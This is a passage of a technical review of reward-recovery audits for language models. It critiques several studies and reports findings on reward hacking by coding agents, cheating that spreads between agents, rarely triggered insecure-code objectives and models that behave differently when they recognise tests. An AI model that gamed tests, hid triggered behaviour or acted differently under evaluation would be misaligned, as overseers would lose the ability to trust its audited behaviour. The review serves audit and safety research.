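2. Supply the pairs in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and track whether the posterior narrows. Use its width to flag texts whose scores are uncertain.
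3. Train the untuned model on the average weights of the final posterior, and compare the result with training on the original classifier.

The researchers applied this to models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they paired responses of about 20 tokens from each version of the model, which is a fairer test than using pairs sorted by toxicity. The recovered reward identified the tuned model's response in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they repeated the experiment with a helpfulness reward instead of the toxicity classifier, the figure was about 73% for both models.

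The difference between toxic and harmless text can't easily explain the 75% accuracy. On high-risk prompts, the untuned models wrote toxic text between 12% and 26% of the time. Even if the rate was 26% and tuning reduced it to zero, a perfect detector of toxic text would get those 26% of pairs right and half of the rest by guessing, for a total of 63%. The recovered reward must therefore have used something more. It may have captured finer degrees of toxicity, which the training reward also scored, or an unintended change in style. An auditor would want to know which, but can't tell from weights on unnamed features.

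The larger model's reward was also better at recognising toxic text on its own, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.83. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards become easier to identify as models grow. But they computed each reward's features from the model under audit, so the larger model also supplied a better encoder. To separate the two effects, they would need to use the same encoder for both models.

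Calibration also looked good, but the reported Brier score for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.053, seems too low. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A pair in the wrong order has a predicted probability below 0.5 for the right answer, so its squared difference is at least 0.25. If 24.8% of pairs are in the wrong order, the score must be at least 0.062. The researchers rescaled their probabilities with an extra fitted curve before measuring calibration, which may explain the discrepancy. If so, the good calibration applies only to the rescaled probabilities, and the recovered reward itself could be less well calibrated.

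#### Uncertainty and inserted markers

In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The uncertainty of the reward separated the affected outputs from the clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and about 0.56 for an ordinary toxicity score. The researchers conclude that auditing the objective reveals shortcuts that auditing the outputs misses.

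The formula for the uncertainty suggests a more modest reading. The reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi_i(y)$, and the posterior treats the weights as independent, with variances $\sigma_i^2$. The variance of a response's score is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat r(y)\big]=\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(y)^2$$

This formula doesn't include the average weights, which determine what the reward favours. The researchers centred the features on their averages, so the variance is large whenever a text's features are unusual. They found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a standard measure of how far a text lies from the training data. This follows almost directly from the formula, though they present it as proof that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs.

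The marker test therefore shows that the method can spot odd text. A toxicity classifier isn't built to do that, so it is a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would use only the distance from the training data, and given the correlation, it would probably do about as well as the method.

Spotting odd text helps an auditor know where not to trust a reward, but it is less useful for finding an unintended objective. If training has taught a model to flatter, flattery will appear throughout the data and look ordinary, so the variance will be low on flattering text.

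#### Whether a narrower posterior means less ambiguity

Bou and colleagues' main claim is that working in rounds makes the reward less ambiguous. They measure the width of the posterior by the log determinant of its covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances. This value fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.752, while the AUC for single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

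Working in rounds can't be the cause by itself. If $D_1$ to $D_5$ are the five batches of data and $\theta$ is the list of weights, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_5)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\prod_{k=1}^{5}p(D_k\mid\theta)$$

With exact calculation, five rounds and one large batch give the same posterior, because multiplying by the five terms one at a time gives the same product as multiplying by them all at once. So either the one-round run used less data, or the difference came from the researchers' approximation of the posterior.

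The paper does not give the number of pairs in the one-round run, but a rough calculation shows that the difference in data could explain most of the drop in the log-determinant from −196 to −897. The calculation assumes that the one-round run used a fifth of the pairs, that the prior variance was 1, and that the 2,048 weights that match Llama-3.2-1B's internal representation all received about the same amount of information. Each batch then adds about the same amount to each weight's precision (1 divided by its variance), so a log-determinant of −196 after one batch implies about −830 after five.

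If the one-round run instead used all the pairs, approximation must explain the entire drop. The fit takes 3,000 optimisation steps per round, so the five-round run also had five times as many steps to converge. Fitting all the pairs in a single round of 15,000 steps would distinguish between these explanations. A result near −897 would rule out any benefit from rounds.

More data reduces the uncertainty from a small sample, but it doesn't help with objectives that the prompts can't separate. The approximation can even hide this ambiguity, because it treats the weights as independent when they often aren't. In the example where the user is always right, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Suppose the prior for each weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the data show that the sum is 2.5, give or take 0.1.

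| Calculation | Accuracy weight | Agreement weight | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | 1.24 ± 0.71 | 1.24 ± 0.71 | −5.3 |
| Posterior that treats the weights as independent | 1.24 ± 0.10 | 1.24 ± 0.10 | −9.2 |

The exact posterior correctly leaves each weight very uncertain, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount fits just as well. The approximate posterior puts both weights at 1.24 with an error of 0.10, which practically excludes the true values of 1 and 1.5. It is less ambiguous by Bou and colleagues' measure, but it is confidently wrong. The log-determinant falls even in the exact calculation, although how much the model favours agreement over accuracy remains just as uncertain as before.

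A posterior also compares only the rewards in its family. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, more data will concentrate the posterior on the best-fitting one, and its uncertainty will shrink towards zero even though the answer is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that weak features can hide structure. An auditor can partly guard against this by fitting several families and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty that no single posterior includes.

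### Distance from the training reward

A developer who has the training reward can measure how far the recovered reward is from it. Patel and colleagues did this in October 2025 to test failure-aware IRL, their method that gives extra weight to pairs of responses that the current reward misorders or scores almost equally. They fitted rewards to 20,000 pairs per model, using prompts chosen for their toxicity. The method can find failures using either labels that show whether each text is toxic or only the gap between the two scores in a pair.

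Their distance is a simplified version of the STARC distance. It subtracts the average score from each reward, rescales both so that the absolute scores add up to 1, and adds up the differences between them. The result runs from 0 to 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions are close to unrelated, so a distance well below that level is unlikely to arise by chance. (That paper uses a scale from 0 to 1 and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, though its formula gives 0.71.)

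For Pythia-410M, Patel and colleagues report these results:

| Fitting method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
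| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier, with an F1 of 0.802, is further from the training reward than either plain method. For normally distributed scores, a distance of 0.709 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 with the training reward, and a distance of 0.822 to about 0.66.

The paper's text contradicts its table. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest distance, up to 24% below the baselines, but in the table the versions without labels have the two highest distances. The 24% matches the drop from 0.822 to 0.628, but both figures are for failure-aware methods. Compared with plain maximum entropy, the largest reduction is 11%. They also report less variation between runs, but the standard deviation of the distance is 0.002 to 0.003 for the plain methods and 0.007 to 0.037 for the failure-aware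 ones.

Only the versions with labels came closer to the training reward than the plain methods did. Those labels identify toxic texts, and the training reward was based on toxicity. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such labels and would have to use one of the versions that did worse.

A recovered reward can classify texts better than another and still be further from the training reward. Good classification requires only that toxic and harmless texts score on opposite sides of a threshold, while the distance also depends on how scores are spread within each group. For example, a reward of 1 for every harmless text and −1 for every toxic one would classify perfectly but capture none of the training reward's variation within each group.

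The appendix of Patel and colleagues gives a second definition of the distance, as the average squared error left after shifting and rescaling the training reward to match the recovered one. This error grows with the scale of the recovered reward, so it can't fairly compare rewards whose scales differ. Both definitions also subtract a single average for all texts, whereas a STARC distance for single responses subtracts an average for each prompt, so they count differences between prompts that behaviour can't reveal.

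#### A smaller set of candidates

Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints on failures shrink the set of rewards that fit. They infer from this that ambiguity can't increase, whether it is measured by the variation between runs or by the distance from the true reward.

The inference about distance doesn't follow, because the set can shrink by excluding the true reward. A detective who dismisses three of five suspects has a less ambiguous case but may have dismissed the culprit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in the smaller set, and the paper's own results include cases in which the distance from the training reward increased.

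The theorem also removes less than it appears to. In the maximum-margin version, suppose the margin for failures is twice the ordinary one. If a linear reward meets the original constraints, doubling all its weights doubles every gap, so the new reward meets the stricter constraints and still ranks responses the same way. The stricter constraints therefore exclude versions of a reward whose weights are too small, but they don't exclude any ranking that was possible before.

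For maximum entropy, the theorem compares the rewards whose loss is below a fixed threshold. The failure-aware method adds to the loss, so fewer rewards stay below the threshold. But doubling the original loss would also leave fewer rewards below the threshold, without adding any information about the model.

With real samples, the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints may already be empty, so it cannot shrink. In the business-plan example, some pairs set a flattering answer from the tuned model against a plain one from the reference model, and others are the reverse. No reward can score flattery both above and below plain answers, so none satisfies all the constraints. The theorem also assumes a linear reward, while the experiments used a small neural network. Attention to failures may still help in practice, but only the experiments can support that.

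Those experiments also show that recovering the reward depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Patel and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which the untuned model's response was toxic and the tuned model's was harmless. Every method recovered the reward less well as such pairs became scarce, and with very few of them, the failure-aware method could do worse than the plain ones. The researchers could enrich their data with informative pairs because they knew they were looking for toxicity.

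### Retraining a model on the recovered reward

Retraining is a stricter test than accuracy on held-out pairs, because a model in training moves towards whatever the reward scores highly, including text that neither original model wrote. Skalse and colleagues, who devised the STARC distance, explain that a test set can't replace retraining because it guarantees accuracy only on texts like those it contains, and optimising a reward necessarily moves the model away from such texts. They also find retraining unsatisfactory, because it takes a lot of compute and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward.

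Bou and colleagues recovered a reward that passed one test but failed the other. After one round of fitting, the reward had an accuracy of 0.76 on pairs, slightly higher than after five rounds. But when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on this first-round reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent, on-topic text.

A failure of this kind is strong evidence against a reward. If a reward scores fragments above the sentences the tuned model writes, it wrongly implies that the model would write fragments. The algorithm is unlikely to be at fault, because it worked normally with the original classifier.

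Bou and colleagues credit the improvement in later rounds to the narrower posterior. However, training used only the posterior's average weights, so the width had no direct effect on the result. The average weights must have improved, possibly because of more data.

A success is harder to interpret. Joselowitz and colleagues retrained their models with good and bad recovered rewards and measured how often the new models wrote toxic text:

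| Reward used for training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original classifier | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward, good run | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Recovered reward, bad run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the check clearly separates the good reward from the bad one. For the larger model, the original training had so little effect that there was hardly anything to reproduce. The bad reward ended up only 1.4 percentage points from the original result, which is close to the original classifier's standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs.

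Patel and colleagues retrained SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, using three different rewards. It wrote toxic text about 9% of the time with a plain recovered reward, 6% with a failure-aware one and 4% with the original classifier. The aim in an audit is to match the original's 4%, so a reward that cut toxicity to zero would be a worse match than the one that reached 6%, even though Patel and colleagues describe less toxicity as better.

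All three studies measured success mainly by toxicity, and any reward that penalises toxic text can pass that test. Even an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier would pass, although it was built without any of the tuned model's responses. Suppose the original training had also taught the model to flatter its readers. A recovered reward that left out flattery would still reproduce the fall in toxicity, and the auditor would approve it.

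Two changes would make the check more informative. The auditor could retrain another model on a reward unrelated to the tuned model, such as that off-the-shelf classifier, and count only improvement over this baseline as evidence. The auditor could also compare the retrained model with the tuned model on many kinds of behaviour, for instance by training a classifier to tell their responses apart. If that classifier does no better than guessing, the recovered reward is enough to reproduce the tuned model's behaviour on the prompts tested. The auditor would need access to the reference model's weights for the retraining, as Beigi and colleagues do for theirs.

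### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of prompt

Before a release, an auditor most needs to know whether a recovered reward predicts what the model will do in situations unlike those in the data. To test this, the auditor has to hold out a whole kind of prompt, such as medical questions or conversations in which the user is wrong, because randomly chosen prompts come from the same mix as the rest.

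If the auditor can compute the reference model's probabilities, the recovered reward gives a numerical prediction for any two responses. When $\hat r$ estimates the reward divided by $\beta$, the prediction is

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ stands for the predicted probabilities. Suppose an auditor fitted a reward to data with no tax questions, and the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user is 0.5 higher than the reward for correcting them. If the reference model agrees with mistaken users on tax questions 10% of the time, the fitted reward predicts that the tuned model will agree about 15.5% of the time.

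An auditor can compare the reward's prediction of 15.5% with two cruder ones. The first assumes that training had no effect on tax questions, which gives 10%. The second assumes that the tuned model agrees with mistaken users as often as it did on earlier topics, which was 62% of the time. If the true figure is about 15%, the reward's prediction is more accurate than either. The auditor needs about 260 responses to distinguish 15.5% from 10%, and should write the prediction down before collecting them.

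None of the three Imperial College studies included a test like this. Patel and colleagues did fit rewards to model-written responses and then test them on a different kind of text, 10,000 comments written by people. The failure-aware reward classified 82% of the comments correctly, compared with 77% for plain maximum entropy. They also fitted rewards to a single type of toxicity, such as insults, and tested them on the other types. Threats had the least in common with the rest. These results show that the rewards can recognise toxicity in unfamiliar text, but not whether the tuned model would avoid writing it.

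In a more controlled test that an auditor could adapt, Joselowitz and colleagues edited individual comments and compared the resulting changes in the recovered and training rewards. When they removed an insult from a complaint about edits to a Wikipedia page, the training reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The larger model's recovered reward also rose, from −8.74 to −2.27, but the smaller model's barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39. When they reworded a polite notice about deleting an article without changing its meaning, the training reward stayed at about 5.2, but the larger model's recovered reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75. The larger model's recovered reward evidently responds to wording as well as toxicity, which the overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

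An audit would run this test with the tuned model's probabilities in place of the training reward. The auditor would change one feature of a prompt or response, such as whether the user is right, and check whether the model's preference between two responses shifts as the recovered reward predicts. If it doesn't, the auditor can add the new prompts to the data and refit. If the new fit works on the new prompts only by becoming worse on the old ones, the reward family may lack a feature it needs, or there may be no single reward that describes the model on both kinds of prompt.

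## Models that maximise no fixed reward or act differently under test

For any behaviour, there is some reward that fits it, but that reward may be a patchwork. It might give points for flattery when the user writes in French and for bluntness when the user writes in English. An auditor couldn't use it to predict how the model would respond to users who write in Spanish. Reward recovery is therefore useful only if a simple reward fits the model's behaviour across many prompts. It also needs a rule that connects the reward to behaviour, such as the assumption that a response's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Either assumption may be false for a language model.

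### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as the rule that maps an agent's reward to its policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the same difficulty arises with any agent whose planner is unknown.

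Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is consistent with any policy. Consider a model that always agrees with the user. It might have a reward that favours agreement and a planner that picks the highest-scoring response, a reward that penalises agreement and a planner that picks the lowest-scoring response, or a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards and agrees. All three predict the same behaviour in every environment, so testing the model in new environments can't distinguish them. The maze experiments of Amin and Singh work only on the assumption that the agent plans well.

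The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, since an agent that competently seeks the worst outcome sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they show that this preference doesn't help:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
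2. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek low scores takes only a few more symbols, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

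The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the sensible pair a one-character name. It also doesn't prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because an account of human bias would need so much detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for a language model, because the training objective already provides a plausible planner, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem.

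An audit can easily rule out some of the strange explanations. Retraining a model on a recovered reward replaces the unknown planner with a known one, so a reward with the wrong sign would produce the opposite behaviour. But retraining may not resolve a more ordinary ambiguity. In the running example, the model agrees with users 92% of the time when they are right and 62% of the time when they are wrong. Weights of 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for agreement explain both figures. So does a weight of 2.5 on accuracy alone, if the model fails to notice 64% of users' mistakes and treats those users as right. The model needs different training if it favours agreement, but better knowledge of the subject if it misses mistakes.

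The auditor can settle this case under the modest assumption that the model can use what it knows whether or not the user has stated an opinion. The auditor asks the same questions with the opinion removed, and if the model answers nearly all of them correctly, it didn't agree out of ignorance. Sampling each question repeatedly gives a second check, provided the model misses the same mistakes each time. A model that agrees out of ignorance would agree 92% of the time on questions where it misses the mistake and 8% of the time on the others, whereas a model with weights of 1 and 1.5 would agree 62% of the time on every question.

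Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that, given minimal assumptions about the planner and reward, data could determine the rest. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take roughly this approach with three open-weight models playing games about shared resources. Their reward has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Their planner can discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last move, choose imprecisely or sometimes choose at random. They presume that the model plans well unless its choices require another explanation, and their planner has no setting for seeking the worst outcome. Estimating the reward and planner together predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning did. Parameters fitted in one game also had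 some predictive value in the others.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

An auditor who can't know the planner exactly has to assume one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how far the true planner can differ from the assumed one before the recovered reward becomes unreliable.

| Error in the assumptions | What happens to the recovered reward |
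|---|---|
| The auditor assumes exponential choice with the wrong $\beta$ | Only its scale changes |
| The auditor assumes exponential choice, but the agent merely takes the best actions most often | It still identifies the best actions, but the rest of the ranking may be wrong |
| The auditor assumes perfect choices, but the agent follows some other rule | Nothing guarantees that it is right |
| The auditor's discount factor or transition probabilities are slightly wrong | It can be very wrong |
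| The auditor's estimate of the policy is slightly wrong | It can be very wrong, at least when the true reward is nearly constant |

The effect of a slightly wrong discount factor is surprising, but it follows from potential shaping. Suppose the agent's discount factor is $\gamma_1$ and the auditor assumes $\gamma_2$. A shaping term that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged is

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

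The part in square brackets is harmless under the auditor's discount factor, but the last part is not. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, the last part adds 10 points to the reward for reaching a state, which could outweigh everything in the agent's reward. The agent's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be, so even a tiny error in the discount factor is unsafe in some cases.

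This is a worst case, and a reward family that excludes large potentials makes it less likely. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners caused large errors in the reward, but better planners reduced them. Learning the planner from data is another option, though Shah and colleagues had serious practical difficulties when they tried it in 2019.

The discount factor and transition probabilities matter for agents that use tools, but not for single responses. A nearly constant reward is a problem even for single responses. If training raised the rate of flattery from 50% to 51%, about a quarter of 1,000-response samples from the tuned model would contain flattery in fewer than half of the responses, and the reward recovered from those samples would have the wrong sign. Rescaling rewards before comparing them, as the STARC distance does, makes this small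 error look like a complete reversal. An auditor should therefore report the size of a recovered reward before rescaling it.

### Evidence on coherent preferences

Even a correct planner is of little use if the model has no stable preferences to recover. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with 25% if choices were random.

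Some of the preferences are probably unintended. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The utilities also partly matched the models' free-form answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote three stronger and three weaker versions of each, and had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements. A series of seven passed if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The average pass rate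 was 59.5%, ranging from 10.1% for a model that had only been pretrained to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

This test is strict because one small dip in six steps fails the whole series. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean about 92% of steps went in the right direction. In direct comparisons between two versions of the same statement, the models chose the better one 97% of the time. The two studies are therefore compatible. Models mostly rank outcomes in a consistent order, with many reversals between neighbouring outcomes, so an auditor has more reason to trust a large difference in a fitted reward than a small one.

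More seriously, the preferences may not affect anything besides the choices that revealed them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the entry written for the model's favoured outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, no better than chance. An explicit appeal to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%, so the models could have done better.

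This result doesn't prove that the preferences are meaningless, because a model trained to do its best on every task might ignore prizes regardless of what it prefers. But it does show that a reward fitted to multiple-choice answers may not predict the quality of the model's writing. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap. Their models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own in standard questionnaires, but gave it almost no weight in the games, so a developer relying on the questionnaires would have expected much more generous behaviour.

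Models can also be inconsistent when judging other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are consistent, the difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. However, no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

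### Goal-directed behaviour in agents

A model answering multiple-choice questions only states a preference, whereas an agent has to act on one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. Its choices became less accurate as grid size and the number of walls increased. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent was following the goal and not some incidental feature of the layout.

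The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The agent collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67% of runs.

An auditor who fitted a reward to these runs would probably find a bonus for keys. The agent might pursue keys, or it might pursue only the goal and wrongly plan as though it needed the key. Both would lead to the same moves. Looking inside the model can help. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to read the agent's activations, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Where the internal map is wrong, a bad move may be a sensible response to a mistaken belief, and the auditor shouldn't change the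 reward to explain it.

Other measures of goal-directedness have tried to address the same problem using behaviour. As Arghal and colleagues summarise them, a 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues is based on how well a proposed utility function predicts what an agent does. A 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues accounts for the agent's abilities, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of a goal. In the same way, auditors could separately test the skills a task needs before interpreting failures as preferences.

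### Whether reward becomes the goal

If a model does have a goal, that goal need not be the training reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the reward only determines how the training algorithm changes the model's weights. It strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded output, whether or not the model represents the reward. An agent that has never tampered with its grader has never been rewarded for it, so training hasn't particularly pushed it towards tampering, even if tampering would earn more reward.

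The opposing view is that training favours aiming at the score over aiming at the intended task, if the model can work out how its answers will be graded. Whenever the two call for different answers in training, a model that aims at the score earns more reward. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy can carry over to other tasks. Turner's argument allows for this outcome, since training could reinforce reasoning about the grader like any other computation, but the two views disagree about how often that happens.

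A model with habits that training reinforced should keep them when the grading changes, so a reward fitted to those habits should still predict its behaviour. A model that aims for a high score should instead adapt its behaviour to the grader it expects. A reward recovered from that model might match the training reward almost perfectly on training prompts, but stop predicting the model's behaviour as soon as it expects a different grader or none.

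An auditor can check whether a model acts differently under test by keeping a task the same and changing only what the prompt says about grading. Vaid (2026) did this with coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade code written just to pass it. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when the prompt said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in otherwise similar teams cheated. The behaviour therefore depends on what the model has read about grading. But this result doesn't show that the model's goal is a high score, because the agents may have taken the sentence as permission to break the rule, which is how Vaid interprets it.

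### Objectives with rare triggers

A model can also have an objective that affects its behaviour only in particular circumstances. Suppose a tuned model behaves exactly like the reference model except when a prompt mentions a certain software library, in which case it writes insecure code 99% of the time. If a fraction $p$ of prompts contain this trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ random prompts does is

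$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1 in 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, an audit has a 9.5% chance of including it at least once in 1,000 prompts and an 86.5% chance in 20,000. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. These figures assume that the trigger is as common in the audit's prompts as in real ones, but a secret password might never appear in the audit.

Even when the sample includes triggered prompts, the fitted reward hardly changes. Suppose both models write insecure code on 1% of ordinary prompts, but the tuned model writes it on 99% of triggered prompts, which make up one prompt in 10,000. The auditor fits a single weight for insecure code to 20,000 pairs of responses. In about 198 ordinary pairs, only the tuned model's response is insecure, and in another 198 only the reference model's is. The trigger adds about two pairs of the first kind, so the estimated weight is $\log(200/198)$, or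 0.01, with a standard error of 0.10. On triggered prompts alone, the true gap is about 9.2. The auditor would conclude that the tuned model's reward neither favours nor penalises insecure code, which is true only for ordinary prompts. In a product that handles ten million prompts a day, triggered prompts would produce about 990 insecure programs daily.

A flexible network could represent the exception, but it is unlikely to learn it from two examples among 20,000, especially with penalties on large weights. Token probabilities help more, because an auditor can examine the few prompts with extreme log-ratios individually instead of averaging them with the rest.

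Opposite rewards in two common settings can also cancel out. If a model's reward for agreeing is 1 with private users and −1 with business customers, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, a single fitted weight will be 0. An auditor who thinks to check for this can find the difference by fitting the reward separately for each group and comparing the weights.

### Models that recognise evaluations

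If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, real use in effect triggers the behaviour an audit is looking for, and the audit may include almost no real use. This concern is growing because both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported more signs of test recognition in their newest models than in earlier ones.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects a reward audit only if the model behaves differently as a result, but the effect can be large. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time when it classifies a prompt as a test and 62% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 90% of the audit's prompts as tests, the auditor will see it agree 24% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model equally likely to agree or correct the user, the recovered reward is 1.1 higher for correcting than for agreeing. After release, if the model never classifies real users' prompts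 as tests, its behaviour implies a reward 0.5 higher for agreeing. Adding more prompts of the same kind to the audit would make the auditor more confident in the wrong ranking.

To check whether the model acts differently under test, the auditor can compare the recovered reward's predictions with the model's behaviour on prompts from real use, if the developer can supply them. Held-out prompts from the same audit won't reveal a difference, because the model recognises those as tests too. If the reward fits the constructed prompts but not the real ones, possible causes include test recognition and ordinary differences in subject and style. To separate these, the auditor can rewrite the same request to look more or less like a test. Asking the model whether it detected a test is less reliable, since a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

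### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to find out whether cheating spreads. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone on the problems with the faulty test, 7% cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

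A reward fitted to the agents working alone would therefore be badly wrong about the teams. If the reference model were equally likely to cheat or not, with $\beta = 1$, cheating would score 2.6 points below honest work for an agent alone and 2.8 points above it for an agent that had seen an accepted cheat. An audit that collects one response at a time, from prompts that don't include other agents' work, has no data on how agents act after seeing an accepted cheat.

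The accepted cheat could have this effect for two reasons. It shows the agent how to pass the test, which is a matter of ability, and it suggests that cheating is allowed, which is closer to a preference. To separate these, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it. Even with an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated.

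Agents can also carry cheating over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although its record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

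In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Although no submission was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A behaviour that is rare when agents are audited singly can therefore become common once they share their work. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. Cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

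The effect also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. A reward auditor could write three versions of a prompt, with the same cheat labelled "accepted", labelled "rejected" and unlabelled, and fit a separate weight on cheating for each version.

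## Searching a recovered reward for unintended objectives

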